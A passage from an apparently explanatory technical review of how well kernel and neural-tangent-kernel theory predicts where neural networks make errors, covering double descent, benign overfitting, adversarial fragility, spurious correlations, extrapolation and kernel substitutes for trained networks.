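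The hypothesis can explain why training a large network for longer on noisy labels may first raise test error and then lower it, since longer training raises the network's effective complexity past n. It can also explain why more data sometimes hurts, since more data moves the threshold towards larger models. For some transformer sizes, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made translation worse.

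Test error may also rise and fall during training because a model learns features with larger variance before the others. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work that gives this explanation for linear models. This order matches the one in which kernel methods learn their eigenfunctions.

The hypothesis is useful for forecasting because training error alone shows roughly where the dangerous range lies, without test labels. But Nakkiran and colleagues have no formula for the width of the range, and use a 10% training error as a working definition of "nearly zero". The hypothesis also predicts only the average error. The formula for noise at a single x suggests which inputs should be most affected at the peak, but these experiments didn't test that.

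### Does it matter for current models?

Double descent has generally not appeared in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). This is likely because early stopping and stochastic gradient descent can remove the effect. The peak is also smaller and easy to miss without added label noise, according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, which summarizes the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues.

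Belkin and colleagues estimated that a model might need a billion parameters to reach the interpolation threshold on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. Wilson points out that many language models aren't overparameterized either. A model that never comes close to fitting all its training data stays below the threshold where the peak occurs, however large it is. For such models, double descent seems a poor guide to where errors will occur, though it could return when someone fine-tunes a large model on a small, noisy dataset until it fits every example.

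Wilson also argues that double descent can be explained without anything specific to neural networks. Physicists described it as early as 1989, and it occurs in linear models. It tracks the effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where α is a constant and the λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions of parameter space. This formula has the same form as the sum of learnabilities. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality rose as the network widened towards the threshold and fell beyond it, along with the test loss.

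The linear calculation supports Wilson on the main point, since the peak in the table above comes from random features, without a neural network. It doesn't explain why larger networks end up with simpler fits. Wilson suggests that flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly, take up a growing share of parameter space, but calls the underlying reason an open question. The older theories that Wilson favours can also give informative error bounds. One such bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an average error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't predict where the errors occur.

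### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

Beyond the peak, fitting noise exactly can become almost harmless on average. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. The theorem uses two effective ranks, which count the directions left after the first k, giving less weight to uneven ones:

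rₖ = (Σ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each sum runs over i > k. If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

σ² (k*/n + n/Rₖ*).

The first k* directions behave as in ordinary regression, where each adds σ²/n to the error. The remaining noise goes into the other directions, and it adds little error if they far outnumber the examples. A matching lower bound shows that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For the fit to recover the target, the total variance Σ λᵢ, with λ₁ set to 1, must also be small compared with n.

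For example, suppose ten directions have variance 1, another 100,000 have variance 0.0001, and there are 1,000 training examples. If b is at most 100, k* is 10 and Rₖ* is 100,000. The expression then equals σ²(0.01 + 0.01), or 2% of the noise variance.

The second 0.01 comes from noise that the fit stores in the small directions. In these directions, every training input has a squared length of about 10, but the inner product of two different inputs is typically only about 0.03. The fit can therefore store each example's noise in a combination of small directions that other inputs barely share. A new input picks up about 0.3% of the noise stored for each example, and squaring this share and summing over 1,000 examples gives about 0.01. The small directions also act as a ridge penalty of about 10 on the large ones, which keeps the noise from distorting the coefficients that matter.

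Benign overfitting is rare if the distribution of inputs stays fixed while n grows. If the variances fall as k^(−a) times a power of log k, it occurs only when a is exactly 1 and the sum of the variances is barely finite. It is much more common when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. The theorem assumes that inputs are built from independent coordinates with light tails, and common kernels don't satisfy this assumption. Under weaker assumptions, Barzilai and Shamir prove that kernel regression overfits benignly in high input dimensions, and their result covers the NTK.

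### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

In real image collections, the number of pixels per image is fixed and the number of images varies. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines how the average error changes as the number of training examples, n, grows and everything else stays fixed.

| Type of fit | Limit of the average error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
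| Benign | The lowest possible | Kernel regression with a ridge; networks stopped early |
| Tempered | Higher than that, but finite and better than guessing | Kernel regression with the Laplace kernel or the ReLU NTK; networks trained to fit every label |
| Catastrophic | Infinite, or no better than guessing | Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no ridge; models at the double descent peak |

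For kernel regression without a ridge, the type of overfitting depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. If they fall as i^(−a), with a greater than 1, the sum of squared learnabilities approaches (1 − 1/a)n. The factor n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) is then a, so noise adds (a − 1)σ² to the error however many examples there are. If the eigenvalues fall faster than any such power, the factor grows without limit as n increases.

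For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK on d-dimensional data, a is (d + 1)/d. Noise therefore adds σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance when d = 10.

The formula can be checked by hand in one dimension, where the Laplace kernel's fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring data points as n grows. At a fraction t of the way along such a line, the prediction has noise variance σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages two thirds of σ². The formula gives σ², so it gets the type of overfitting right but its value is somewhat too large. Such an error might be expected from a theory that replaces eigenfunctions with Gaussian variables. The noise affects predictions all the way between data points, and even at the midpoint, where the variance is smallest, it is half of σ².

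Experiments with ordinary networks mostly fit the scheme. Mallinar and colleagues trained large ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the labels. When the networks fitted every label, more training images did not reduce the error to zero. In the classification experiments, the error on clean test images approached roughly the share of flipped training labels, so 10% noise would give about 10% error. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets whose training was stopped early came close to zero error despite the noise. These datasets were of moderate size, and how far the scheme applies to much larger ones is still an open question.

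A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would also make errors at exactly the rate of the flipped labels, because a random neighbour has a wrong label with that probability. Each of these errors would lie next to a mislabelled example. The neighbourhoods of mislabelled examples are therefore an obvious place to look for a network's errors, although the matching rate doesn't prove that networks fail there.

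### Spikes around mislabelled examples

An exact fit in few dimensions can be benign only if it is very steep near the noisy labels. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a range of kernels, including the ReLU NTK. With ordinary kernels, a fixed share of the n training inputs are each surrounded by a region of volume about 1/n where an exact fit misses the true function by a fixed amount. Together these regions fill a fixed share of the input space, so the error does not approach zero as n grows.

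The remedy is to add a narrow spike to the kernel. The new kernel is k(x, x′) + ρq(x, x′), where k is smooth, ρ is small, and q is 1 when the two inputs coincide and almost 0 unless they are very close. On the training inputs, the added term is nearly ρ times the identity matrix. The weights are therefore w = (K + ρI)⁻¹y, the weights of regression with a ridge of ρ. The fit at x is

Σ wⱼk(x, xⱼ) + ρ Σ wⱼq(x, xⱼ).

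The first sum is the smooth ridge fit. At training input xᵢ, the second sum is ρwᵢ, the difference between the label yᵢ and the smooth fit. Away from the training inputs, the second sum is almost zero. The sum of the two therefore passes through every label, including the wrong ones, but stays close to the smooth curve away from the training inputs.

The theorem allows spikes so narrow that n of them together fill at most about 1/n of the input space. With 1,000 examples, the noise then adds at most about 0.001σ² to the mean squared error through the spikes, but the error at the worst of the 1,000 noisy labels is probably more than 3σ. The average error can therefore become nearly zero while the uniform error stays as large as the noise.

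Haas and colleagues achieved the same in a network by adding a fast sine wave with an amplitude of 0.014 to the ReLU activation. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points around a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points with broad bends and generalized badly, while the modified network fitted them with spikes and came close to the best possible error. Removing the sine wave from the trained network left the smooth part of the fit.

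The location of the errors is about as predictable as it could be in these designed networks. The spike term at x estimates the harm that noise does there, and it can be computed without the true answer. But once computed, the term can also be subtracted, which is more useful than predicting the errors. Ordinary networks have no separate spike term. A forecaster would have to find suspicious training labels, for example by comparing each one with a smoother fit, and then distrust the network near them. That is a group prediction, and its value depends on how far the harm spreads from each label.

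### Small changes to the input

A random new input rarely lands on a narrow spike, but someone who can move the input can look for one. Suppose 20 faulty thermometers are evenly spaced around the 100 km ring road, and each produces a spike 1 m wide. The spikes cover 20 m, or 0.02% of the road. But every point on the road is within 2.5 km of a spike, so anyone who can move the input that far can always cause an error.

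*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a network with four fully connected layers to fit every label in a synthetic dataset, and varied the share of wrong labels. When the data in each class were spread out enough, the ordinary test error stayed close to zero over a range of noise levels, while the error on slightly altered inputs rose sharply. Some of the altered inputs that fooled the network lay very close to mislabelled training points. When each class was tightly bunched, the network couldn't memorize the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. These results support a link between memorizing wrong labels and errors on altered inputs, both in how often the errors occur and in where they occur, though the data were simple.

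The conditions for benign overfitting in linear regression lead to the same fragility. A change of length ε to the input can alter the output by as much as ε‖β̂‖. Fitting pure noise gives β̂ an expected squared length of at least σ²n/Σ λᵢ. Benign overfitting requires Σ λᵢ to become small compared with n, so the condition that keeps the average error low also makes the coefficients grow. In the example with 100,010 directions, the noise gives β̂ a length of about 10σ. Inputs there have a typical length of about 4.5, so changing one by 0.1, roughly 2% of its length, can shift the prediction by about σ. The typical error due to noise at an unaltered input is only about 0.14σ. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also finds that benign overfitting makes the error under attack grow very large, even if the true function is robust.

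Adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst small alteration of each training example, can avoid this fragility. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that if the alterations are moderate, linear classifiers trained this way can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error on both ordinary and altered inputs. Predicting fragility therefore requires knowing how a model was trained as well as whether it fits noise.

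### Larger models and minority groups

Overfitting can also concentrate errors in a recognizable kind of input. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found on two image datasets that enlarging a model well past the interpolation threshold can reduce its average error while increasing its error on minority groups. These groups are inputs that break a spurious correlation, which is a link that holds in most of the data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, if most boats in the data appear on water, boats on a green background are a minority group.

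The analysis by Sagawa and colleagues relies on large models being biased towards memorizing as few examples as possible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training images have the expected background and 100 don't. A rule based on background leaves those 100 to memorize. If a rule based on the object's shape, which is harder to make out, fails on 15% of images in both groups, it leaves 150 to memorize, so a large model learns the background rule. Memorizing the 100 exceptions doesn't help the model classify new boats on green backgrounds, so it gets them wrong.

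A common remedy is to give minority examples more weight in the loss. With a weight of 9, the background rule's mistakes have a total weight of 900, while the shape rule's have a total weight of 270, with 135 from each group. A small model that can't memorize should therefore switch to the shape rule. A large model fits every example, so each example's loss is zero whatever its weight, and the minimum-norm fit doesn't change. Discarding most of the majority does change the fit, because with 100 images from each group, the background rule leaves 100 images to memorize and the shape rule leaves only 30. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that discarding majority examples achieved low minority error in large models, while reweighting failed.

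*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that Sagawa and colleagues showed the harm of larger models when training uses a reweighted loss, which leaves open the effect of size in ordinary training. The paper studies ordinary training by replacing the meaningful part of an input with an unrelated one, keeping the background, and measuring how much the model's output still follows the original label. It proves a trade-off between this dependence and the test loss. Relying on the background can lower the average error as long as new data resemble the training data, so a low average error does not guarantee a low error on the minority.

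These results suggest that someone who knows the spurious feature and how common the exceptions are could predict, before testing, which groups of images a model will do badly on. Using this prediction on unlabelled images is harder. Suppose the 1,000 images consist of 450 boats on water, 50 boats on green, 450 other objects on green and 50 on water. A model that follows the background alone would get 10% of similar new images wrong, and the error rate would be the same for green backgrounds as for water. Knowing the background therefore doesn't help to find the errors. They occur where the background doesn't match the object, and detecting that requires another way of recognizing a boat.

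## Inputs outside the range of the training data

In the last example, boats on green backgrounds are rare but present in the training data. The error formulas for wide networks cover shifts towards such rare inputs. Other inputs, such as weather more extreme than any on record, lie outside the range of the training data. The labels don't directly constrain the network's output there, but theory can often predict its form.

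### Straight lines away from the data

Suppose a ReLU network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1, x² has value 1 and slope 2. If the network continues along that tangent line, it outputs 2x − 1 for x > 1. At x = 3, it outputs 5, but the correct value is 9. The error is (x − 1)², which grows with distance from the training range.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a very wide network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime, trained with squared loss. As t grows, the slope of the output along the points tv, for any direction v, approaches a constant that depends on v and the training data. The difference between the slope and this constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

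The proof relies on where the hidden units switch on and off. A unit with weights w and added constant b switches at most once along the ray, at t = −b/(w · v). In the lazy regime, w and b stay close to their random starting values. If these are independent standard normal variables, only about 3.2% of the units switch beyond t = 10 and 0.32% beyond t = 100. Once almost no units are left to switch, the output is almost linear.

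The kernel norm gives a quick check on this result. Because s(x) = ⟨s, k(·, x)⟩, a fit s satisfies |s(x)| ≤ ‖s‖ √k(x, x). For the ReLU NTK, k(x, x) grows as the square of the distance from the origin, so the fit grows at most in proportion to that distance. Such a network therefore cannot follow x² indefinitely, whatever finite training set is used.

Any ReLU network of finite size consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear. Experiments by Xu and colleagues show that this happens close to the training data. They trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The theorem doesn't imply that the final slope equals the slope at the edge of the data, so the 5 in the example is an approximation.

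### Which targets survive

Only targets that are nearly linear along rays from the origin can match this behaviour. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well under many training settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends where an input is zero but is linear along every ray from the origin.

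Even when the target is linear, how well a network extrapolates depends on its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, a network in the lazy regime converges to the linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows. When they held one coordinate of the training inputs fixed or restricted the signs of some coordinates, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest that spurious correlations do harm in the same way, because such correlations leave some combinations of features out of the training data.

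Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give two conditions for accurate extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the data must determine which representable function is the target. The function |x| meets both conditions if the training interval includes zero, and a ReLU network then extrapolates it with essentially no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets only the first condition if the training data cover only three of them.

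Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes outside its data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is convincing for inputs arbitrarily far from the data, but an approximation can still be accurate enough to use closer to it. The criterion is also hard to apply in advance because it requires knowing the generating process.

### Smooth activations and the region near the origin

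Many current networks use the GELU activation, zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z. We might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side of the data and flatten on the other.

Rocha and colleagues found that a network's output usually grows on both sides of the training range. Two units with opposite input weights add up to xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x), which approaches |x| in both directions. Their network of 64 units, trained on x² between −3 and 3, had 34 positive input weights and 30 negative ones. Far from the data, its slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the slopes of x² at the edges of the training range, 6 and −6. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Across several widths, 14 of 15 networks grew in both directions,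 and the exception had only positive input weights.

Because sigmoid units are bounded, a network of them levelled off outside the training range. It did so near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target is 9 at both edges of the data. The activation function could therefore be used to predict that the output would flatten, but not at what height. When Xu and colleagues tried other activations, networks extrapolated well only when the activation resembled the target, and not always then. With a quadratic activation, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic target well but four-layer networks did not, because extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

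The location of the origin also matters. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) considers training inputs that all lie extremely far away in one direction and a test input near the origin. Kim proves that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network is then approximately quadratic around the test input. This is compatible with the straight lines found far out, because on any line through the origin, half of the units switch within a distance of 1 from it, so the output can bend there without any data nearby. The setting is extreme, but it suggests that moving the zero of a measurement scale, for instance from Celsius to kelvin, can change how a network extrapolates.

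### Falling back to a constant

Networks that process images and text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards the constant prediction with the lowest training loss. With squared loss, this constant is the average label, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

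Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with new inputs such as corrupted photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by other customers. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The evidence from the reviews is weaker, because they kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified, which may have favoured uncertain predictions.

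Their explanation is that the weights in later layers respond mainly to the few directions that the training inputs use. An unfamiliar input has less of its internal signal along those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and what remains comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction. Networks trained to predict a standard deviation gave larger ones for unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs themselves don't simply shrink.

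A designer can exploit this drift by choosing a loss for which the best constant prediction leads to a safe action. Suppose a system classifies inputs into ten equally common classes, earning 1 for a right answer, losing 4 for a wrong one and getting 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. On unfamiliar inputs, a network trained to predict these rewards should drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and so abstain more often. The network did abstain more often in the experiments, while a standard classifier almost never abstained.

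Unfamiliar inputs do not always move predictions towards the constant. Digits altered to fool a classifier moved its predictions further from the constant and produced larger internal signals. The predictions of a network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but not when they contained scattered noisy pixels. The predicted ages rose as the noise increased, perhaps because the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore lack the features that a network relies on, or contain exaggerated versions of them.

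### When outputs grow and when they level off

To reconcile the two accounts, Rocha and colleagues propose that outputs grow without bound only in regression networks without normalization. They expect constant outputs from classifiers, from normalized networks and for high-dimensional inputs.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer anywhere in a very wide, fully connected network keeps k(x, x) below some constant C. The inequality used above then gives |s(x)| ≤ ‖s‖ √C at every input. They also show that without layer normalization, some training sets make the network's output, averaged over random initializations, grow without limit.

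For example, when the normalization follows the first layer, the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, measured after appending a constant coordinate to each. If that coordinate is 1, the inputs 1 and 3 are 27° apart, while 10 and 1,000 are only 6° apart, so the output can change little beyond 10.

Ziomek and colleagues tested this on a protein regression task, training small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variance among the larger proteins, against 31% without it. On new proteins from the training range, all the networks explained 58–60%. XGBoost, a method that adds up decision trees, explained only 27% for the larger proteins even though its outputs are also bounded, so a bounded output alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ziomek and colleagues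 acknowledge that levelling off is the wrong behaviour when the target continues in a straight line.

Normalization can't be the whole explanation for the drift to a constant, because Kang and colleagues found similar internal patterns in networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization (which uses averages over a batch of examples) and with none. The kind of shift may matter more. The theorem on straight lines concerns inputs that keep getting larger, whereas blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch changes its pattern but keeps the pixel values in their usual range.

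A classifier doesn't necessarily fall back to the class frequencies far from its training data, even though its probabilities are bounded. If a ReLU classifier has no bias terms, multiplying its input by 3 also multiplies its output scores by 3. When the scores for its two classes differ by 2, it gives the favoured class a probability of 88%. Tripling the input raises the difference to 6 and the probability to 99.8%, even if both classes are equally common in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

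A forecaster should therefore ask whether the new inputs are larger versions of familiar ones or lack the familiar features. This is only a rough guide, and Kang and colleagues do not settle which properties of a shift determine how far predictions move toward the constant.

### Combinations that never occur in training

An input can also be new when each of its parts appeared in the training data. Arithmetic and logic allow so many combinations that training data leave some out, as *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) points out. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies such gaps for inputs made up of +1s and −1s.

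Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of different coordinates. The degree of a product is the number of coordinates in it. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, and the network never sees an input in which both coordinates are −1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the training data equally well and has a lower degree:

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Target x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
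| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −3 |

The minimum-degree solution is the function that fits the data with the least possible weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on. Abbe and colleagues proved that random features models, in which only the output weights are trained, approach this solution as the width and the number of coordinates grow. The proof requires that the target depend on only a few of the coordinates and that the activation function meet certain conditions. ReLU doesn't fully meet them and has a weaker bias toward the minimum-degree solution.

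The reason is again the preference for a small norm. With d coordinates, expressing a product of k of them takes squared output weights of order d^k. If d is 100, a product of two coordinates needs squared output weights about 100 times as large as a single coordinate does. Training therefore favors low-degree functions, much as spectral bias favors low-frequency ones.

In experiments with 15 coordinates, random features models and transformers that process the whole input at once came very close to the minimum-degree solution. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers retained part of the higher-degree term. The bias toward low degree can also fade when nearly all the coordinates matter. When the input had only four coordinates, one of them frozen during training, a transformer almost recovered the product of all four. Adding a few irrelevant coordinates made it learn the lower-degree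 solution instead.

A vote among three people gives a more detailed forecast. The majority is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. If the first two voters never both vote −1 in training, the minimum-degree solution is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

When the first two voters both vote −1, the formula reduces to 2x₃ − 1. The true majority is then −1 regardless of the third vote, but the formula gives −3 if the third vote is −1 and 1 if it is +1. The −3 has the right sign, but anyone who knows that valid outputs are ±1 can see that something is wrong. The 1 looks normal but is the wrong result. The same low-degree preference helps explain why some networks fail on inputs longer than those in training.

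### From the output to the error

In the vote example, the training data determine the minimum-degree solution, so we can calculate the expected output on the unseen combinations without knowing the true majority there. But we need the true majority to tell which outputs are wrong. The quadratic example has the same limitation. A target that equals x² up to 1 and then continues as 2x − 1 produces the same training data, and for that target the network's answer of 5 at x = 3 is correct.

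Partial knowledge of the target can be enough to predict the error at a single input without a label there. Suppose we know that beyond the edge of the data, the target's slope increases by at least m per unit of distance. A network that continues in a straight line at the edge slope is then too low by at least mh²/2 at a distance h from the edge. If m = 1 and the data end at x = 1, the network's answer at x = 3 is at least 2 too low.

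If a network predicts the average training label for every shifted input, its average squared error on those inputs equals the variance of their labels plus the squared difference between their mean label and the training mean.

The simplest alternative to these forecasts is to distrust every input outside the training range. For a single numerical input like x, checking the range takes one comparison. Someone who knows how the target function curves can also use the theory to predict the direction and minimum size of the error. Without that knowledge, the theory gives little reason to distrust one input outside the range more than another.

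## Experiments on networks of ordinary size

Most of the forecasts so far assume a fixed kernel, but the kernels of ordinary networks change during training. To find out how much of the theory still holds for them, researchers compare ordinary networks with kernel methods that use the empirical NTK, the kernel computed from the gradients of a particular finite network.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

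In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) built a series of tasks that kernel theory could rank in advance. They kept the CIFAR-10 photographs, discarded the labels and computed the eigenfunctions of a network's NTK before training. Each eigenfunction then defined a two-class task, in which an image's label was the eigenfunction's sign at that image.

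In theory, tasks with smaller eigenvalues are harder. Both the networks and their linearized versions did become less accurate as the eigenvalues shrank. ResNet18 also took more steps to fit the harder tasks, and its weights moved further. But the linearized versions were much more accurate than the networks themselves.

In another series of tasks, the correct label depended only on which side of a flat boundary an input lay, and the researchers varied the boundary's direction. The kernel again predicted which directions would be hard for convolutional networks, but this time the networks clearly beat their linearized versions. The kernel could therefore rank tasks by difficulty, but it couldn't predict how accurate a network would be, or even whether the network would beat the kernel method.

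The kernel norm of an arbitrary task is hard to estimate because it depends on the kernel's smallest eigenvalues. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead use the alignment between the labels and the kernel, which is the average of f(x)K(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. For example, suppose the inputs are two nearly identical pictures of a cat and two of a lorry. Each picture has similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with its near-copy and 0.1 with each of the other two. If the cats are labelled +1 and the lorries −1, the alignment is 0.4. If each near-identical pair has one picture labelled +1 and one labelled −1, the alignment is 0.05. With labels of ±1, the squared kernel norm is at least 1 divided by the alignment, which gives lower bounds of 2.5 for the first task and 20 for the second.

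Calculating the alignment takes only an untrained network and some labelled examples, so researchers could use it to compare tasks before training. However, it predicts only how well a network will generalize overall on each task.

The accuracies differ because the kernel adapts to the labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the 500th eigenfunction. During training, the kernel's alignment with that eigenfunction grew far more than its alignment with any other among the first thousand. This adaptation helps networks fit their training data quickly, but it can make them generalize worse. The researchers also trained a ResNet18 on the 400th eigenfunction and used its final kernel in a linear model. That model learned faster than one with the initial kernel but was much less accurate on new images.

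On a more natural task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, adaptation greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. These networks outperformed their linearized versions mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, a network can fit the data without moving far from its starting weights, so the linear approximation stays accurate.

### A gap that widens with more data

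Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly this gap grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and compared it with two kernel methods. One used the network's empirical NTK at the start of training, and the other used the NTK of an infinitely wide version of the network. For all three methods, the test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

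| Model | β | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in data | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 49% | 10-fold |
| Infinitely wide NTK | 0.213 | 61% | 26-fold |
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | 65% | 42-fold |

If the network and the infinitely wide NTK had the same error with 1,000 examples, the NTK's error would be 1.9 times the network's with a million. An error formula based on the initial kernel would therefore become less accurate for the network as the training set grew, even if it were exact at 1,000 examples.

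The difference between the exponents persisted when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, the optimizer and the stopping time, and at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels. All three models become identical at infinite width, so a wide enough network must lose its advantage. With 4,000 training images, as the network grew wider, its error first fell, then rose towards that of the infinitely wide NTK.

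Networks are equivalent to kernels when their width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the number of examples is usually much larger than the width. The image problems in these tests were small, which may explain why the eigenlearning formulas accurately predicted the errors of networks with 500 units per layer.

A kernel taken from the network after training does much better. Vyas and colleagues trained the network on n images, computed its final kernel and fitted a kernel method to the same n images. The kernel method was almost as accurate as the network. But when they took the kernel after training on 16,000 images and used it for training sets of every size, the exponent was only 0.103. To match the network at each size, they had to retrain the network at that size, so the final kernel can't be used to forecast the effect of collecting more data.

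The initial kernel accurately described the network's behavior for only about the first 140 batches of training, or half a pass through the data. The network's kernel then started to change, and it kept improving for most of the remaining training. These experiments used two-class problems with small images, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that every dataset and architecture behaves this way.

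### Reproducing a network's mistakes

The comparisons so far concern average accuracy. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared networks with kernel substitutes on individual inputs. They built each substitute in three steps.

1. They trained the network in the usual way.
2. They measured the similarity of two inputs by the angle between the trained network's gradients, combining the gradients for all classes. An input has similarity 1 with itself.
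3. They trained a linear classifier on the original training labels. Its features were an input's similarities to all the training examples.

The main measure of agreement between the network and the substitute is Kendall's τ. The two models agree on a pair of test inputs if both assign the higher correct-class probability to the same input. τ is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the models ordered between 85% and 94% of pairs the same way.

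Kendall's τ does not measure which wrong class a model chooses. Engel and colleagues therefore also counted the inputs that both models assigned to the same wrong class, and divided that count by the number of inputs that at least one model got wrong. This ratio was 0.75 for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. If the two models rarely made different mistakes on the same image, the substitute reproduced about 600 of the network's roughly 690 errors on 10,000 test images. The ratio was 0.67 for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable English.

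These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Engel and colleagues calculate that two accurate but otherwise unrelated models could have a τ of about 0.5 on a balanced two-class task, because half of all pairs contain one input from each class and both models order nearly all of those correctly. That calculation uses the score for one fixed class. The experiments used the probability of the correct class, for which the baseline would be close to zero if the models were independent. But some inputs are hard for almost any model, so the most informative baseline would be the agreement between two separately trained networks.

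The choice of kernel also depends on what the substitute is for. With BERT, a kernel based only on the features in the last layer reproduced the network's errors better, raising the shared misclassification rate from 0.67 to 0.91. But it reproduced the network's degrees of confidence less well, lowering τ from 0.81 to 0.52.

Agreement was lower when Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave all of those images the same label. A 21-layer network trained on this data assigned that label to new images with a yellow square. On clean test images, τ was 0.64 and shared misclassification was 0.44, but on images with the square these fell to 0.57 and 0.12. Engel and colleagues also found that similar substitutes failed to reproduce a network's behaviour on inputs altered to fool it. A substitute that works well on ordinary inputs may therefore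 predict deliberately induced failures poorly.

The researchers could still identify the affected images from the gradient similarities. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the yellow square. This caught every affected image, and 99.99% of the flagged images were affected. The method required knowing which training images had been altered, but not the test labels. It resembles the earlier idea of distrusting a network near its mislabelled training examples, with distance measured by the network's gradients.

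A kernel substitute describes a trained network but doesn't predict its errors. Computing the kernel requires the final weights, and anyone who has those can run the network for its exact output with much less computation. Neither the output nor the substitute shows whether an answer is right. The substitute is more useful for explaining an answer, because its score is a sum of contributions from individual training examples. Computing the full kernel for ResNet18 took 389 hours, but randomly compressing the gradients reduced this to about an hour.

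### Lines between training and test inputs

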